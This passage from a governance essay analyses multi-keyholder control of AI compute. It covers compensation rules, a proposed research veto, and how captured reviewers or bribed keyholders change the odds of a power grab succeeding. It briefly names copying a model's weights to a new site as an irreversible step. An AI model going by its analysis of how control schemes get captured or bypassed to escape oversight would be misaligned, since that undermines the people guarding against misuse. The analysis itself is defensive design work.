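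Compensation also helps when nobody knows the ally's true costs. In the earlier example, where signing cost the ally's government either 10 or 60, the host's best offer failed half the time and earned the host 45 on average. If an assessor awarded the ally 35, the average of the two costs, the job would always run and the host would keep 65. But an ally whose real cost was 60 would lose 25 and might regret joining.

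In a freeze, the answer depends on what counts as harm. A rival that values the host's delay at 120 would claim 120 for its lost chance to catch up. If the assessor accepted the claim, the host would have to pay 120 to run a job worth 100, so it would not run the job and the freeze would succeed. Courts don't normally compensate a company because its competitor got better, and founders would do well to write the same rule into the agreement.

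None of this works against a power grab. Compensation can't repair a successful coup, and the person who owes it would control the treasury and probably the courts. Even a large deposit held abroad would be small compared with the value of controlling a country. Calabresi and Melamed make a similar argument for why the law punishes thieves instead of just charging them for what they took. If it only charged them, anyone could take anything by paying its assessed value, and owners would in effect lose the right to refuse. Keyholders would lose their veto in the same way if a usurper could override their objections by paying compensation.

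Compensation therefore suits uses whose worst outcome someone can reverse, such as adding another hospital to an approved service, but not steps like copying a model's weights to a new site.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the law forbids people to sell even when both sides are willing, such as votes in an election. Founders could treat signatures the same way, so that a keyholder could consent or refuse but not accept anything in return. This would hamper extortionists, as well as usurpers hoping to buy a signature. It would not prevent a freeze, because a rival who wants delay isn't asking for anything in return. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the two sides need not write their bargain down, as with the apparent trade of Turkey's consent for fighter jets.

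### The case for a stronger veto

Some researchers think the greater danger is that people who see a problem have no power to stop it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that AI research reaches the military through a series of ordinary decisions about grants, licences and partnerships. Ethics boards and impact statements record the risks, but nobody can act on them. Responsibility is spread across many offices, institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't, and people complete the paperwork instead of changing the decision.

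Sahoo and colleagues propose a binding veto over the transfer and use of research, but not over inquiry or publication. Universities, funders and others could set it up without a new treaty. The veto would apply only on grounds set beforehand, such as credible military integration or surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. A committee would decide, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. People from the communities at risk would have an equal say with technical experts. The best precedent they give is the review boards that must approve American research on human subjects. These boards can stop a study before it starts, and Sahoo and colleagues credit them with making serious abuses rare.

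The proposal meets two of the four tests by design, since it fixes the grounds for a veto and allows an appeal. Its mathematical support is weak. In the paper's model, a chain of six offices with no veto enforces only about 13% of the responsibility it should, and adding a veto raises this to 100% only because the model assumes it does. The trigger of "credible military integration" is very wide. It could cover missile warning as well as a private army, so a committee could use it to block almost anything a defence ministry wanted.

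Protection against retaliation is harder to judge. An honest keyholder needs it, because a president might threaten to cut off an ally's weapons for refusing to support a coup. Henderson warned of a milder form of this problem, in which Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. But fear of retaliation also discourages hold-ups, and a rule that protected every refusal would protect extortionate ones too. Founders might let a host respond to a refusal with one of its own, as with mutual keys, but forbid it to retaliate through arms supplies or trade. This would at least keep a dispute about one job from spreading to the two countries' other dealings.

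Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture the bodies that hold the veto. An appeals panel has the same weakness and may be the easier target, because one panel can undo the refusals of several keyholders.

### Capturing the reviewer

The table adds a reviewer to the five-of-seven rule. It assumes that a usurper has a 10% chance of capturing the reviewer, that the reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly upholding a block, and that everyone is independent.

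| Rule | Chance that a grab succeeds | Chance that a legitimate use stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five of seven, no reviewer | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| The reviewer alone can overturn a block | 10% | 0.26% |
| The reviewer can overturn a block if three keyholders have signed | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| The reviewer can overturn a block if four keyholders have signed | 0.043% | 0.50% |

A reviewer who can overturn any refusal alone makes the other keys almost useless. Letting the reviewer overturn a refusal only when four keyholders have signed works much better, but this makes the reviewer an eighth keyholder under a five-of-eight rule, and calling that keyholder a court doesn't make it harder to capture.

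The reviewer's location matters a great deal. Suppose again that the four host-country keyholders are compromised together and the three foreign ones refuse together. Without a reviewer, a grab succeeds 2.7% of the time and keyholders block 10.3% of legitimate uses. With the four-signature version, the chance of a successful grab rises to 10% if the reviewer is in the host country and is compromised with the others, but only to 3.4% if the reviewer is independent and abroad. The independent reviewer would also cut blocked legitimate uses to 4.1%. However, the host would have to give a foreign reviewer a say over its own data centres, which governments rarely welcome.

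Founders could draw the reviewers by lot after each refusal, so that a usurper wouldn't know whom to bribe. Suppose a usurper controls three reviewers in a pool of 15 and each case goes to a panel of three. The usurper's reviewers would have a majority on 8% of panels and fill every seat on 0.2%, so requiring a unanimous panel to overturn a refusal would protect well against a coup. But if an extortionate ally controlled three reviewers instead, at least one would sit on 52% of panels and could stop the panel from overturning the ally's refusal. As with keyholders drawn by lot, each request should get only one draw.

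Review also takes time. The International Court of Justice took six months to answer the General Assembly's question. The American courts moved fast by their own standards, and Anthropic won a temporary order from Judge Lin 17 days after suing. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Almost nine months after the first filings, the courts still had not given a final answer.

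A safer reviewer would have no power to start the chips. It could rule after the event that a refusal was a hold-up, then fine the keyholder or suspend the keyholder's benefits from the scheme. The prospect of a penalty would reduce what a keyholder could demand, as in the earlier bargaining example. A usurper who captured this reviewer could not authorise any jobs, but over several years could fine honest keyholders until they stopped refusing. The fines would therefore need a ceiling, and the reviewer should never be able to take away a key.
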